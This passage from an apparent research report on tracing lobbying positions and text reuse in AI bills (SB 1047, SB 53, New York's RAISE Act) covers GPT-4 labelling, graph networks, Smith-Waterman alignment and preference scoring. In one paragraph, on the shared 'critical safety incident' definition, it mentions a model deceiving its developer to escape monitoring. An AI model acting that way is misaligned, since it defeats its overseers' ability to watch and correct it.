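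GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, classified the lines that remained. The researchers gave it each line with the bill's number and titles and asked for one of five labels: support, oppose, amend, monitor or mention. A line beginning "defeat S. 23 and H.R. 1249" counted as opposition. The "mention" label, for lines that revealed no position, was necessary because the official titles of many bills begin "To amend", which a simple keyword search would mistake for a request to change the bill.

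Under the labelling rules, a group that endorsed specific parts of a bill counted as a supporter of the whole bill, and a group that opposed specific parts counted as an opponent. If the Alliance for Secure AI had described its mixed view of the Great American AI Act in a lobbying report, it would have qualified for both labels. Kim and colleagues dropped any group with more than one position on a bill, so the Alliance would not have appeared in the final dataset.

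Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 96.9 percent of 391 lines. But this test included only lines on which the two researchers had chosen the same label, so it left out the ambiguous ones, where GPT-4 would probably do worse. In a second check, GPT-4's label matched MapLight's for 91 percent of the 1,182 positions that appeared in both datasets. This is stronger evidence because MapLight's staff had worked from other documents, but the second check covered only support and opposition.

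GPT-4 produced 82,421 positions from the wording of reports, but far more often the wording didn't indicate a position. For these cases, Kim and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from how things are connected. Their graph linked interest groups to the bills they had lobbied on and the lobbyists they had hired. It also linked legislators to the bills they had sponsored or cosponsored, and lobbyists to the legislators they had once worked for.

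The model starts with a list of numbers describing each item in the graph, such as a group's industry and state or a bill's subject. It repeatedly updates each list by combining it with the lists of neighbouring items, so that information travels along several links. It then combines the numbers for a group and a bill to estimate the probability of each position the group could take. If two groups usually lobby in similar ways, one group's known position on a bill serves as evidence about the other's. The model was poor at recognising requests for amendment, so the researchers merged "amend" and "monitor" into one category, "engage".

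The model was trained on GPT-4's labels and 22,635 MapLight positions, with a fifth of the data held back for testing. In that test, its labels were correct 78.5 percent of the time. A simpler version that used only groups and bills reached 76.1 percent, so the information about legislators and lobbyists added little.

The model was worst at finding opponents. Kim and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of predicted opponents who really are opponents) with recall (*R*, the share of real opponents that the model finds):

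F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score was 79 for support and 81 for engagement, but only 64 for opposition. If precision and recall for opposition were equal, more than a third of the predicted opponents would be wrongly labeled, and the model would miss more than a third of the real opponents.

The researchers then kept only predictions to which the model gave a probability above 0.9. This cut-off is strict, since a standard rule for balancing missed cases against false alarms had suggested a minimum of about 0.58. It should remove many errors, but the published accuracy figures cover all the test predictions, not just the confident ones. It may also remove real opponents, because the model often fails to identify them with confidence. Opposition makes up 6.9 percent of the positions GPT-4 assigned but only 2.8 percent of the predictions above the cut-off.

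| Source of the position | Support | Oppose | Amend or monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report's wording | 25,099 | 5,706 | 51,616 | 82,421 |
| Prediction from the network | 54,204 | 5,456 | 137,023 | 196,683 |
| Both | 79,303 | 11,162 | 188,639 | 279,104 |

About two thirds of the 279,104 positions are in the "amend or monitor" column, which doesn't show whether the group supported or opposed the bill. About 70 percent of all the positions are network predictions. Only 30,805 positions, or 11 percent, are clearly for or against a bill and based on a lobbyist's own words.

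### Using the estimates for one AI bill

The dataset suits questions about thousands of bills, such as which industries oppose environmental rules, because many individual errors cancel out in an average. It is less suited to finding out who opposed a single bill, where errors are not averaged out. It has an average of between six and seven positions per bill, of which about two are for or against the bill, and roughly one recorded opponent for every four bills.

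The data end in 2022, but a researcher could run the same method on newer reports. Anthropic's filing for April to June 2026 suggests the method would reveal little about who supports or opposes a bill. The company's vague entry for the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act contains none of the keywords, so the network model could at best produce a guess. A report that named the Great American AI Act, which had no bill number yet, would have failed the first filter.

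The guess would be especially risky with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same industry and lobby on many of the same subjects, so the model would tend to predict that they agree, but they are on opposite sides on the Massachusetts evaluators. The method therefore works worst for moat-building provisions, which ought to divide similar companies.

Another problem is that the researchers trained the model on groups that had revealed a position somewhere, then applied it to groups that had not. Groups may stay quiet because their views are unusual for their industry, and the tests could not detect this.

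### Placing groups on a common scale

Once researchers have many of the groups' positions, they can place the groups on a single scale, much as political scientists do with legislators' votes. Kim and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. They treated the groups as students and the bills as questions.

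Each group *i* has a score θᵢ. Each bill *j* has a location *b*ⱼ on the same scale and a slope *a*ⱼ, which measures how sharply the bill divides the groups. When the only choices are support and oppose, the probability that a group supports the bill is:

P(support) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

A group whose score equals the bill's location is equally likely to support or oppose it. If the bill's slope is positive, groups above that point tend to support the bill and groups below it tend to oppose it. A negative slope reverses this. The software estimates the scores, locations and slopes that best fit the recorded positions.

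Kim and colleagues call the resulting group scores Lobbying Position Scores, or LPscores. They left out all "engage" positions, groups that had lobbied on fewer than ten bills, and bills that fewer than ten groups had lobbied on, which left 1,796 groups and 2,020 bills. Real estate, oil and gas, and conservative groups scored high, while public-sector unions, environmental groups and human rights groups scored low.

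CFscores, an older measure than LPscores, estimate a group's ideology from the candidates it gives money to. Among 218 groups that had both scores, the correlation between the two was only 0.19. Campaign donations are therefore a poor substitute for knowing what a group thinks of particular bills.

LPscores would be little help with AI bills. Many AI safety groups are new and work on few bills, so most would fail the ten-bill test. The coalitions also don't follow the usual divide between business and labour. For example, a California district council of the iron workers' union supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, alongside AI start-ups such as Elicit.

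Hall and colleagues criticise such scales because most groups take no position on most bills. An anti-abortion group, for example, may ignore hundreds of conservative bills that its score implies it would support. Hall and colleagues prefer a stochastic block model, which sorts groups and bills into blocks at the same time, so that the groups in one block tend to support and oppose the same blocks of bills. The model estimates the number of blocks from the data, and also whether a group will take a position at all. It would suit AI coalitions better than a single axis, but it needs many bills, and there have been only a handful on frontier AI.

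### Who took sides on the California bills

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of SB 1047 lists 41 supporters and 9 opponents. The three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. Other supporters included AI safety organisations, small technology companies and the iron workers. All nine opponents were business or trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. None of the largest AI developers appeared on either list.

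By the end of August 2024 the balance had reversed. More than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included Google, OpenAI, Meta, venture capital firms, members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco.

The bill had become milder in the meantime. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener had amended it to meet the concerns of industry, academics and open-source developers. The number of opponents therefore can't measure how harsh the text was. It probably reflects how close the bill was to passing and how well its opponents had organised. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which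 supported the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had activated a network of AI companies.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Congress. On bills that stalled during floor debate, opposition and requests for amendment rose late in the process. They reported the same for vetoed bills, but had only three of them.

Open Philanthropy had funded at least two of the 41 listed supporters, Redwood Research and FAR AI, as well as the charity associated with the Action Fund. Treating every name as an independent judgement would therefore overcount support, just as counting every company in a venture capital firm's portfolio would overcount opposition. In a simple tally, a marketing agency's letter also counts as much as one from the Chamber of Commerce, which represents thousands of businesses.

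Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed instead to polls showing "overwhelming, bipartisan support" among the public. Polls at least sample people who have not organised. But the office was promoting Wiener's own bill, and people's answers about an unfamiliar law depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 56 supporters, 5 opponents and 4 groups that would oppose the bill unless it were amended. Encode appears under three names, so there are at most 54 distinct supporters. The supporters include labour unions, child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media, and Anthropic, the only frontier developer on any of the lists. Google, Meta and OpenAI are absent, though trade associations may have represented them.

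Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had more opponents than supporters. He signed SB 53, which had about six supporters for every opponent, even counting the four groups that wanted amendments as opponents. But two bills are too few to show that the tallies influenced him, and SB 53 also imposed much lighter requirements than SB 1047.

Groups on the same side of a bill may care about different provisions. The University of California supported SB 53, which would create a public computing cluster, CalCompute, within the university if possible. The cluster may have mattered more to the university than the bill's incident reporting provisions. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 but praised its plan for CalCompute.

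The letters are more useful than the lists because they often address single provisions. Anthropic praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies through its $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to that threshold in a joint letter, arguing that small developers can also build dangerous models.

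Letters may also show that two companies share an argument but reach opposite positions. In an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), OpenAI told Wiener that it preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws". A year later Anthropic also wrote that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but it supported SB 53 because AI would advance before Washington acted. OpenAI's argument was about which government should regulate, so it reveals little about the company's view of any provision in SB 1047.

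### Tying each position to a dated version

If a group's position is undated, it may refer to an earlier version of the bill. The Assembly committee published its SB 53 analysis on 11 September 2025, six days after the latest amendments, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. In the letters, the three associations referred to the bill "as amended September 5th", so their position clearly applies to that version. For a group that appears only on the committee's list, the researcher has to find the original letter to check which version it addressed.

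A group's listed position can also stay the same despite large changes to the bill. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Commerce and its allies as opposed to SB 53 unless amended, and a September analysis listed the same position. Between the two analyses, legislators removed the independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The associations thanked Wiener for the improvements and asked for more.

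Official data can also miss these changes. Hawaii has required lobbyists to report their positions since 2025, but only twice per session. *Bills, Backers, and Blocs* (Gordner and Moore, 2025) points out that a group may appear with a single position even if it supported an early draft and opposed a later one.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) noted that it had dropped its opposition to a pesticide bill after the amendments of 26 June 2024 and was now neutral. A researcher can record positions on AI bills in the same way, with the date of the text, the group's exact position, the provisions it named and the document that proves the position. For example, Anthropic (2024) was "support if amended" on the version of SB 1047 before the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, so an entry that read only "Anthropic: support" would be wrong for that date.

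Supporters and opponents are harder to identify for New York's RAISE Act than for the other two bills. The state's committees do not publish lists of them as California's do, and in 2025 its lobbyists did not have to report their positions. A researcher has to work out who was on each side from individual letters and public statements.

The dates matter even more for RAISE because it has two versions, the one the legislature passed in June 2025 and the one Hochul negotiated. The June version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly committee's comparison with SB 53. A company that opposed that version may have accepted the negotiated one, and a safety group that supported it may have found the final terms too weak. Leading the Future's spending against Bores suggests that its donors disliked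 the act, but it doesn't show which version or provisions they disliked.

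## Matching bill text to drafts written by interest groups

To learn whether an interest group's wording reached a bill, researchers compare the bill with drafts the group wrote. They look for text reuse, meaning passages similar enough to suggest that one document copied the other or that both copied a third. The comparison works clause by clause, so it is well suited to attributing individual provisions. A journalist has used it to link one software company's draft to AI bills in six states. A close match is strong evidence that two texts are related but weaker evidence of who wrote the words first, and it can't show why a legislator adopted them.

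### Finding and scoring shared passages

Researchers first collect texts that a bill might have copied, such as published model bills, leaked stakeholder drafts and earlier bills from other states. They strip out line numbers and page headers, then try to remove boilerplate, the stock clauses legislative lawyers use, because a computer would otherwise count it as borrowing.

Comparing every passage with every other would take too long, so the next step is to discard pairs that share little text. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, divided 28,891 versions of bills from the 2009–2010 Congress into 119,704 sections, which made 7.2 billion possible pairs. They kept only pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences, ignoring sequences that appeared more than 100 times. That left about 1.6 million pairs, few enough to compare closely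 in a couple of hours.

The close comparison used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. It finds the best-matching stretch within two texts and ignores the text around it. This suits legislation because a single page written by a lobbyist may appear inside a 900-page bill.

The algorithm fills in a chart with one row for each word of the first text (*x*₁, *x*₂ and so on) and one column for each word of the second (*y*₁, *y*₂ and so on). In a simple version, two identical words score *s* = 2, two different words score *s* = −1, and skipping a word in either text costs *g* = 1. The edges of the chart start at zero, and each cell takes the largest of four numbers:

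H(*i*, *j*) = max { 0, H(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), H(*i*−1, *j*) − *g*, H(*i*, *j*−1) − *g* }

The second number is the score for pairing the two words with each other. The third and fourth are the scores for skipping a word in one text. The zero lets a new match begin anywhere, so unrelated text before a shared passage doesn't lower that passage's score. The highest number in the chart is the score of the best match, and tracing back from that cell to a zero recovers the matching words.

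A phrase from the frontier AI laws shows how the chart works. These laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". One of the four kinds of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically. The paper quotes the shared definition with "outside the context", but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has "outside of the context". The missing "of" may be a slip, but the algorithm still has to treat it as a gap.

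| | outside | the | context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **outside** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **of** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **the** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **context** | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The best score is 5, because three matching words earn 6 points and one skipped word loses 1. From "uses deceptive techniques" to the end of the definition, the two texts share 38 words and score 75 out of a possible 76.

Wilkerson and his colleagues scored characters instead of words. Each matching character added 2 points and each mismatch subtracted 1. Opening a gap subtracted 5 points, and each skipped character subtracted another 0.5, so one long insertion lowers the score far less than many short ones of the same total length. Legislators often add a whole phrase to borrowed text, and this scoring keeps the passages on either side in a single match.

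This scoring also makes important changes look small. SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if it is a theft "that results in death or bodily injury". California legislators added those seven words in the last weeks before passage, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). The addition lowers the score by about 25 points, which thirteen matching characters anywhere else in the passage would offset. Someone therefore has to read each match before drawing conclusions from it.

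### A copied clause in two states' codes

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both let a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it publishes. Both require the developer to explain what it removed and keep the original for five years. The New York clause, as given on Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is nearly identical to the one in SB 53. Each version has two sentences and 104 words, and 97 of the words match. The other seven are "such" in New York and "the" or "those" in California. New York statutes often use "such", so the changes probably reflect the house style of the state's drafters.

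With 2 points for each match and −1 for each mismatch, the clause scores 187 and its first sentence alone scores 94. The Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a search tool that uses this scoring, gave its builders a decent set of matches only at scores above 100. Letter-by-letter scoring gives a similar result. Wilkerson and his colleagues set their cutoff at 1,046 points, which takes at least 523 matching characters. The whole clause scores about 1,250 and its first sentence about 625. Either system would therefore flag the whole clause but miss a bill that copied only one of its sentences, even though a reader would have no doubt about the copying.

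A researcher who cares about single provisions should therefore use a lower cutoff and accept more false alarms. That is practical for three or four frontier AI laws, which a person can read in full, but not for the tens of thousands of bills state legislatures consider each year.

### What the large searches found

To choose their cutoff, Wilkerson and colleagues had three people read 3,400 matches between the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and other bills. About 16 percent of the matches shared a policy idea, and the largest group was boilerplate. Trained on these judgements, the system found 97.3 percent of the shared ideas, but only 65 percent of the matches it flagged were genuine. Most false alarms were stock clauses that the boilerplate filter had missed.

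Of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections in 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills had become law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204 bills, though they unanimously opposed the act. Looking only at the act's sponsor and the votes for it would have missed all of the earlier bills. The same could happen with a federal AI package that included clauses from bills that had stalled in committee.

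The Legislative Influence Detector applied the method to the states in 2015. Its collection held more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model texts written by lobbyists. For each document, a search engine retrieved the 100 most similar texts, and Smith-Waterman then aligned them word by word. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) reports 45,405 matches between bills and 14,137 between model texts and bills. A Wisconsin abortion bill from 2015, for example, matched a Louisiana bill from 2012 almost perfectly, apart from misspellings and formatting. Matches between bills were more common partly because the collection held far more bills than model texts, but legislators also copy one another. A lobbyist's clause may therefore reach a state through another state's bill rather than directly from the lobbyist.

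In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained a classifier to recognise bills that shared wording or underlying concepts with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group. They ran it on all state legislation from 1995 to 2013 and estimated that 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8 percent of all those introduced) and 1,573 enacted bills (about 0.7 percent of all those enacted) were derived from the proposals. The group's bills were therefore no more likely than others to pass.

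Legislatures with few staff, short sessions and part-time members were more likely to introduce and enact bills based on interest groups' drafts. The frontier AI laws come from California, New York and Illinois, which have some of the best-staffed legislatures in the country. Wholesale copying from a lobbying group should be less common there, though this may not hold for single clauses.

In a larger search, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018, with more than 2,100 model bills that reporters had gathered from websites, news stories and interviews. If a bill and a model shared a subject keyword and a string of at least six words, a computer scored the pair out of 100, using the longest shared string and the numbers of shared strings of five or more and ten or more words. Reporters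 counted only bills that scored 80 or above. They estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 bills that scored lower.

The reporters chose a high threshold because they were going to accuse named legislators of copying. That threshold makes the published count a minimum. If a legislator took an idea from a model bill and had staff write it in new words, the computer would not flag the bill.

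### When the words change

Legislative lawyers routinely rewrite outside drafts, so paraphrasing often causes missed matches. Smith-Waterman also aligns text in order, so moving a sentence from the start of a clause to the end can split one long match into two short ones.

The first version of the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025 and the State Senate publishes, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". SB 53's deception category requires conduct that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Both are about evidence of rising danger, but the alignment matches only "increased" and "risk" and gives a score of 3. The June text applied its test to every kind of incident, though, while three of SB 53's four kinds require actual harm. A good method would have to recognise both the shared idea and the changed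 duty.

Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, trained language models to classify how similar two subsections are. Nine people sorted 4,721 pairs of subsections from congressional bills into five classes: identical, almost identical, related, partially related and unrelated. The researchers separated the first two classes because a single word can change a policy, as when a tax credit becomes a tax exemption. They compared three language models with a classifier that used only the Smith-Waterman score.

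The best models had an average F1 score across the five classes of about 77, against 37.7 for Smith-Waterman, which was at a disadvantage because a single number can't easily separate five classes. Training one model on 10,000 artificial pairs before the human-labelled pairs raised its score to 79.9. The artificial pairs were made by swapping, deleting and inserting words in real subsections. The models were weak on "partially related" pairs, which share only one or two policy ideas and are where attribution most needs help. The best F1 score for this class was 51.9. A company's exemption inside an otherwise unrelated bill would probably fall into it.

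Language models can also compare bills with documents that contain no legislative language. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, had models summarise lobby groups' position papers and members' speeches. For about 89,000 amendments, they gave a model the old and new wording and asked it to write the sentence a lobbyist would have used to request the change. They measured how close these sentences were in meaning to the position papers. The model correctly recognised that changing "shall" to "should" turns a duty into a recommendation. It tended to invent reasons when members added or deleted whole articles, so the researchers left those amendments out.

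The researchers checked their results against records of which members and lobby groups had shared each other's posts on Twitter. The best version of the method had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that it ranked a pair with such a link above a pair without one 77 percent of the time. The researchers warned that a match shows only that a member and a lobby group probably hold similar views. The method therefore lacks the main strength of text reuse, which is that two people are much less likely to write the same fifty words independently than to reach the same opinion.

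Researchers could use a language model to sort the letters on a bill like SB 53, in which companies and safety groups describe the changes they want in ordinary prose. The model would suggest which request matches which amendment, and a person would check the dates.

### Workday's draft and the state AI bills

Workday, a large maker of human resources software, is the best-documented case of a company whose draft language appears in state AI bills. These bills concern automated decisions about jobs, housing and the like, not frontier models. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* is based partly on a copy of Workday's model bill marked confidential. The reporter, Suzanne Smalley, found language closely resembling the model bill's central elements in bills introduced in January and February 2024 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York,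 Rhode Island and Washington.

Critics objected most to one line, which appeared in at least six states with slightly different wording. It limits the rules to tools that someone built, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law", since an employer could avoid the rules by claiming that a person made the final choice. Workday defended the distinction, saying that an informed human who remains in control is accountable for the decision. On either view, it is a burden-reducing provision because it leaves many users of such software with no duties under the bill.

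In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a collaboration between Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested Smalley's finding on a larger scale. They compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, dated January 2023 to mid-April 2025, with three model bills. They split every text into sentences and scored similarity based on how many insertions and deletions turn one sentence into another. They counted a bill as "highly similar" if at least ten sentences of a model bill, each ten words or longer, reached 80 percent similarity to sentences in the bill.

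| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | To mid-April 2025 | Where legislators introduced similar bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington (1 each) |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah (1 each) |

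The civil rights group's text appeared in more bills than Workday's did. The clearest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the ACLU had endorsed. It follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but omits the section on data security. At most 25 of the 1,804 bills resembled any of the three models, so most AI bills either came from somewhere else or borrowed less. Union and consumer groups write models too. Consumer Reports is preparing one to introduce "in friendly states", according to the Communications Workers of America's guide *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026).

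Pham and her colleagues largely confirmed The Record's list, except that Connecticut's SB 2 fell below their threshold and Oklahoma's HB 3835 exceeded it. They examined only the latest version of each bill, while Smalley was writing weeks after the Connecticut bill appeared, when its sponsor was still revising it. Both findings on SB 2 could be right if later amendments removed some of Workday's wording. CWA cites a much higher figure, at least 11 states, from an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology. CWA's guide lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation without a rule for deciding which bills qualify, so its number is the least useful of the three.

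The ten-sentence threshold also meant that Pham and her colleagues would not have counted a bill that copied only the "controlling factor" line, which was the case that worried the critics. They shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping an average of 23 percent of each bill's text, which could have hidden more matches.

Interviews show that the language reached legislators in different ways in different states. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut said that he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model bill. His account and the matching text together make a strong case that Workday influenced the early version of the Connecticut bill. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said that he worked with Workday and several other technology companies, so a shared clause there might have come from any of them.

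In Illinois and Rhode Island, Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance. That can be true even though the bills match. Maroney ran a working group of legislators from many states, Workday presented its ideas to that group, and Shavers had discussed his bill with a California legislator. Legislators could have shared the company's wording with one another as ordinary professional courtesy, with no lobbying contact for any state to record.

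California's AB 2930 shows how official labels can mislead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024) calls the bill "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside group formally proposed it. Yet Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing the bill quoted the Workday lobbyist Chandler Morse, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Legislators later changed the text, and Workday moved from endorsing the bill to "support if amended", as Pluribus News reported. The match with Workday's draft therefore supports attributing the bill as introduced to Workday, but not the later versions, which the company no longer endorsed.

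Three bills from 2023 resemble the Workday model, but The Record reported on the leaked draft in 2024. If Workday wrote its draft after those bills appeared, it may have taken some of its wording from them. Morse told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals, which makes it more likely that the company's text came first, but a dated copy would settle the question.

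### The direction of copying in New York

An alignment score is the same whichever text comes first. Dates usually show which text borrowed from the other, but they can fail when two bills move through different legislatures at once, and a bill may be published months after its sponsors circulated a draft. Wilkerson and colleagues met this problem when they extended their study from the Affordable Care Act to the whole Congress, because a bill that eventually became law might have inspired the other bills it resembled.

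The amended RAISE Act clearly borrowed from California's SB 53. Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, which was already law, according to City & State New York (2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's two sponsors, confirmed to the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. New York's rule on stolen model weights also includes the condition about death or injury that California added shortly before passage, so its drafters must have worked from a late version of SB 53.

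The amendment, published as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the whole article that legislators passed in June. The San Francisco Public Press reported, without giving a method, that the "industry-friendly provisions" New York took from California match the original by about 95 percent. That figure is believable for the copied sections, since the redaction clause matches by 93 percent on a plain count of words. New York's list of what an incident report must contain, as printed by the insurance publisher IRMI, is word for word the same as California's.

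The 95 percent figure covers only the provisions that the newspaper had identified as transplanted and friendly to industry. Text chosen because it looks copied will naturally have a high match rate, so the figure doesn't show that New York's law is 95 percent the same as California's, or that industry wrote 95 percent of it. For example, developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York but within 15 days in California. If New York's drafters changed only the number and the unit, a word-by-word alignment score would fall by six points, though the deadline is five times as short.

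The percentage also gives every line the same weight. According to the Public Press, 12 copied lines in a 455-line amendment narrowed New York's duty to report incidents. Those lines are under 3 percent of the text, but the newspaper argued that they turned an early-warning system into a record of disasters that had already happened.

The Illinois act's definition of a critical safety incident is the same as those in the California and New York acts, so the definition alone can't show which one Illinois legislators copied. Editors of old manuscripts trace copies by looking for small peculiarities that only some of them share. If the Illinois act had "such" in the places where New York's does, that would point to New York as its source. If it had "the" throughout, that would point to California, though Illinois drafters might have changed "such" back to "the" to suit their own style.

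Two texts can also match because both copied an older one. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". This wording follows a definition that was published by the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries, and adopted by lawmakers in many places. A company's draft and a state bill could both contain the phrase without either copying the other. Before treating a shared definition as evidence of influence, a researcher should search for it in international standards, executive orders and earlier statutes.

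### When nobody has the source

A search can match a bill only to drafts in its collection, and most stakeholder drafts never become public. The largest collections, of 2,100 and 2,400 texts, contain only published or leaked drafts. Text from well-known producers of model bills, such as ALEC, is therefore easier to detect than two paragraphs that a company emails to an aide. Anthropic, unusually, published its federal proposal, so anyone can compare it with the bills.

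Burgess, Giraudy and Adar (2016), in *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, tried to work around the missing drafts. Their system, LobbyBack, groups bills that share passages and reconstructs the text each group has in common, which they call a "prototype". They tested the reconstructions against known model bills, found them accurate, and applied the system to more than 550,000 bills. A researcher can use a prototype to see what a hidden draft may have contained, and so recognise the draft more easily if it surfaces. The prototype can't identify the draft's author or show that a hidden draft existed. Given the California, New York and Illinois laws, such a system would probably produce something very close to SB 53, which is the first of the three laws rather than a hidden draft.

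The origin of SB 53's own wording is harder to trace. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Senate's analysis of the bill, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Industry lobbyists objected to early versions, and lawmakers softened the bill before it passed. When New York copied SB 53, it therefore adopted both text that safety groups had sponsored and changes that companies had welcomed, and the overlap with California's text doesn't distinguish between them.

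The Public Press asked Senator Wiener for documents about his contact with industry during the drafting of the law, and he did not respond. Legislative officials declined to release them, and the state's open-records law has an exemption for legislative bodies that shields lawmakers' correspondence. Text matching can show that New York's condition about death or bodily injury came from California, but not who asked for it there.

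## Comparing a bill's successive versions with what each party asked for

Most amendments change a few words that weren't copied from anywhere, so text matching can't attribute them. Researchers can instead put a bill's versions in date order and check each change against what companies and advocacy groups had already requested in writing. Preference attainment is the share of a party's requests that the final text satisfies, or how far the text moved towards those requests. It shows who got what they wanted, but the public record for SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act seldom shows whether they got it because they asked.

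### Scoring the requests

The researcher first breaks each letter into separate requests and ties each one to a provision. This works best before reading the final bill, because someone who knows the outcome may interpret a vague request to fit it.

The next step is to collect every version of the bill. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve for SB 1047, ten of them amended versions dated between March and August 2024. Web copies can misrepresent amendments. The copy of the 3 July version, for example, runs deleted and inserted words together, so it seems to require both a certificate from an accredited auditor and a yearly audit, although legislators had replaced the certificate with the audit.

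In its simplest form, preference attainment is:

PA = *m* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of requests a party made and *m* is the number that the final text satisfies. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) discusses this approach alongside two others, tracing how a decision came about and asking participants who influenced it. Measuring attainment can pick up influence through private channels, but it also counts requests that were met by luck.

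A second form measures distance. Heike Klüver, in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (2009), tested software that estimates policy positions from the words in documents, so that a researcher can see whether a policy moved closer to a group. For a single provision with a number in it, the calculation is simple:

A = 1 − |*x* − *y*₁| / |*x* − *y*₀|

The party asked for *x* when the provision stood at *y*₀, and the provision ended at *y*₁. A score of 1 means the party got everything it asked for, 0 means nothing changed, and a negative score means the text moved away from the request.

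SB 1047's rule on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, shows why distance can matter. A company that fine-tuned someone else's large model heavily enough would have become its legal developer. Anthropic wanted this to apply only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The July text had a computing-power threshold but no minimum cost, and the final text added a minimum of $10 million. Matching the "$10 million" in both documents would wrongly mark the request as met, because the bill covered original models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, so 10 percent would always have been the greater figure. For a model that cost $200 million, Anthropic's request meant a $20 million minimum, so the final text scores 0.5. For a model that cost $1 billion, it scores 0.1.

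Most provisions contain no number, so someone has to judge whether the final text grants a request fully, partly or not at all.

### SB 1047, request by request

Anthropic made six major requests and nine minor ones in its "support if amended" letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table compares them with the bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August. "Safety plan" stands for the bill's "safety and security protocol", a developer's written procedures for preventing catastrophes.

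| Anthropic's request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Major** | | |
| Before any harm occurs, enforce only against missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation | Partly |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Added | Met |
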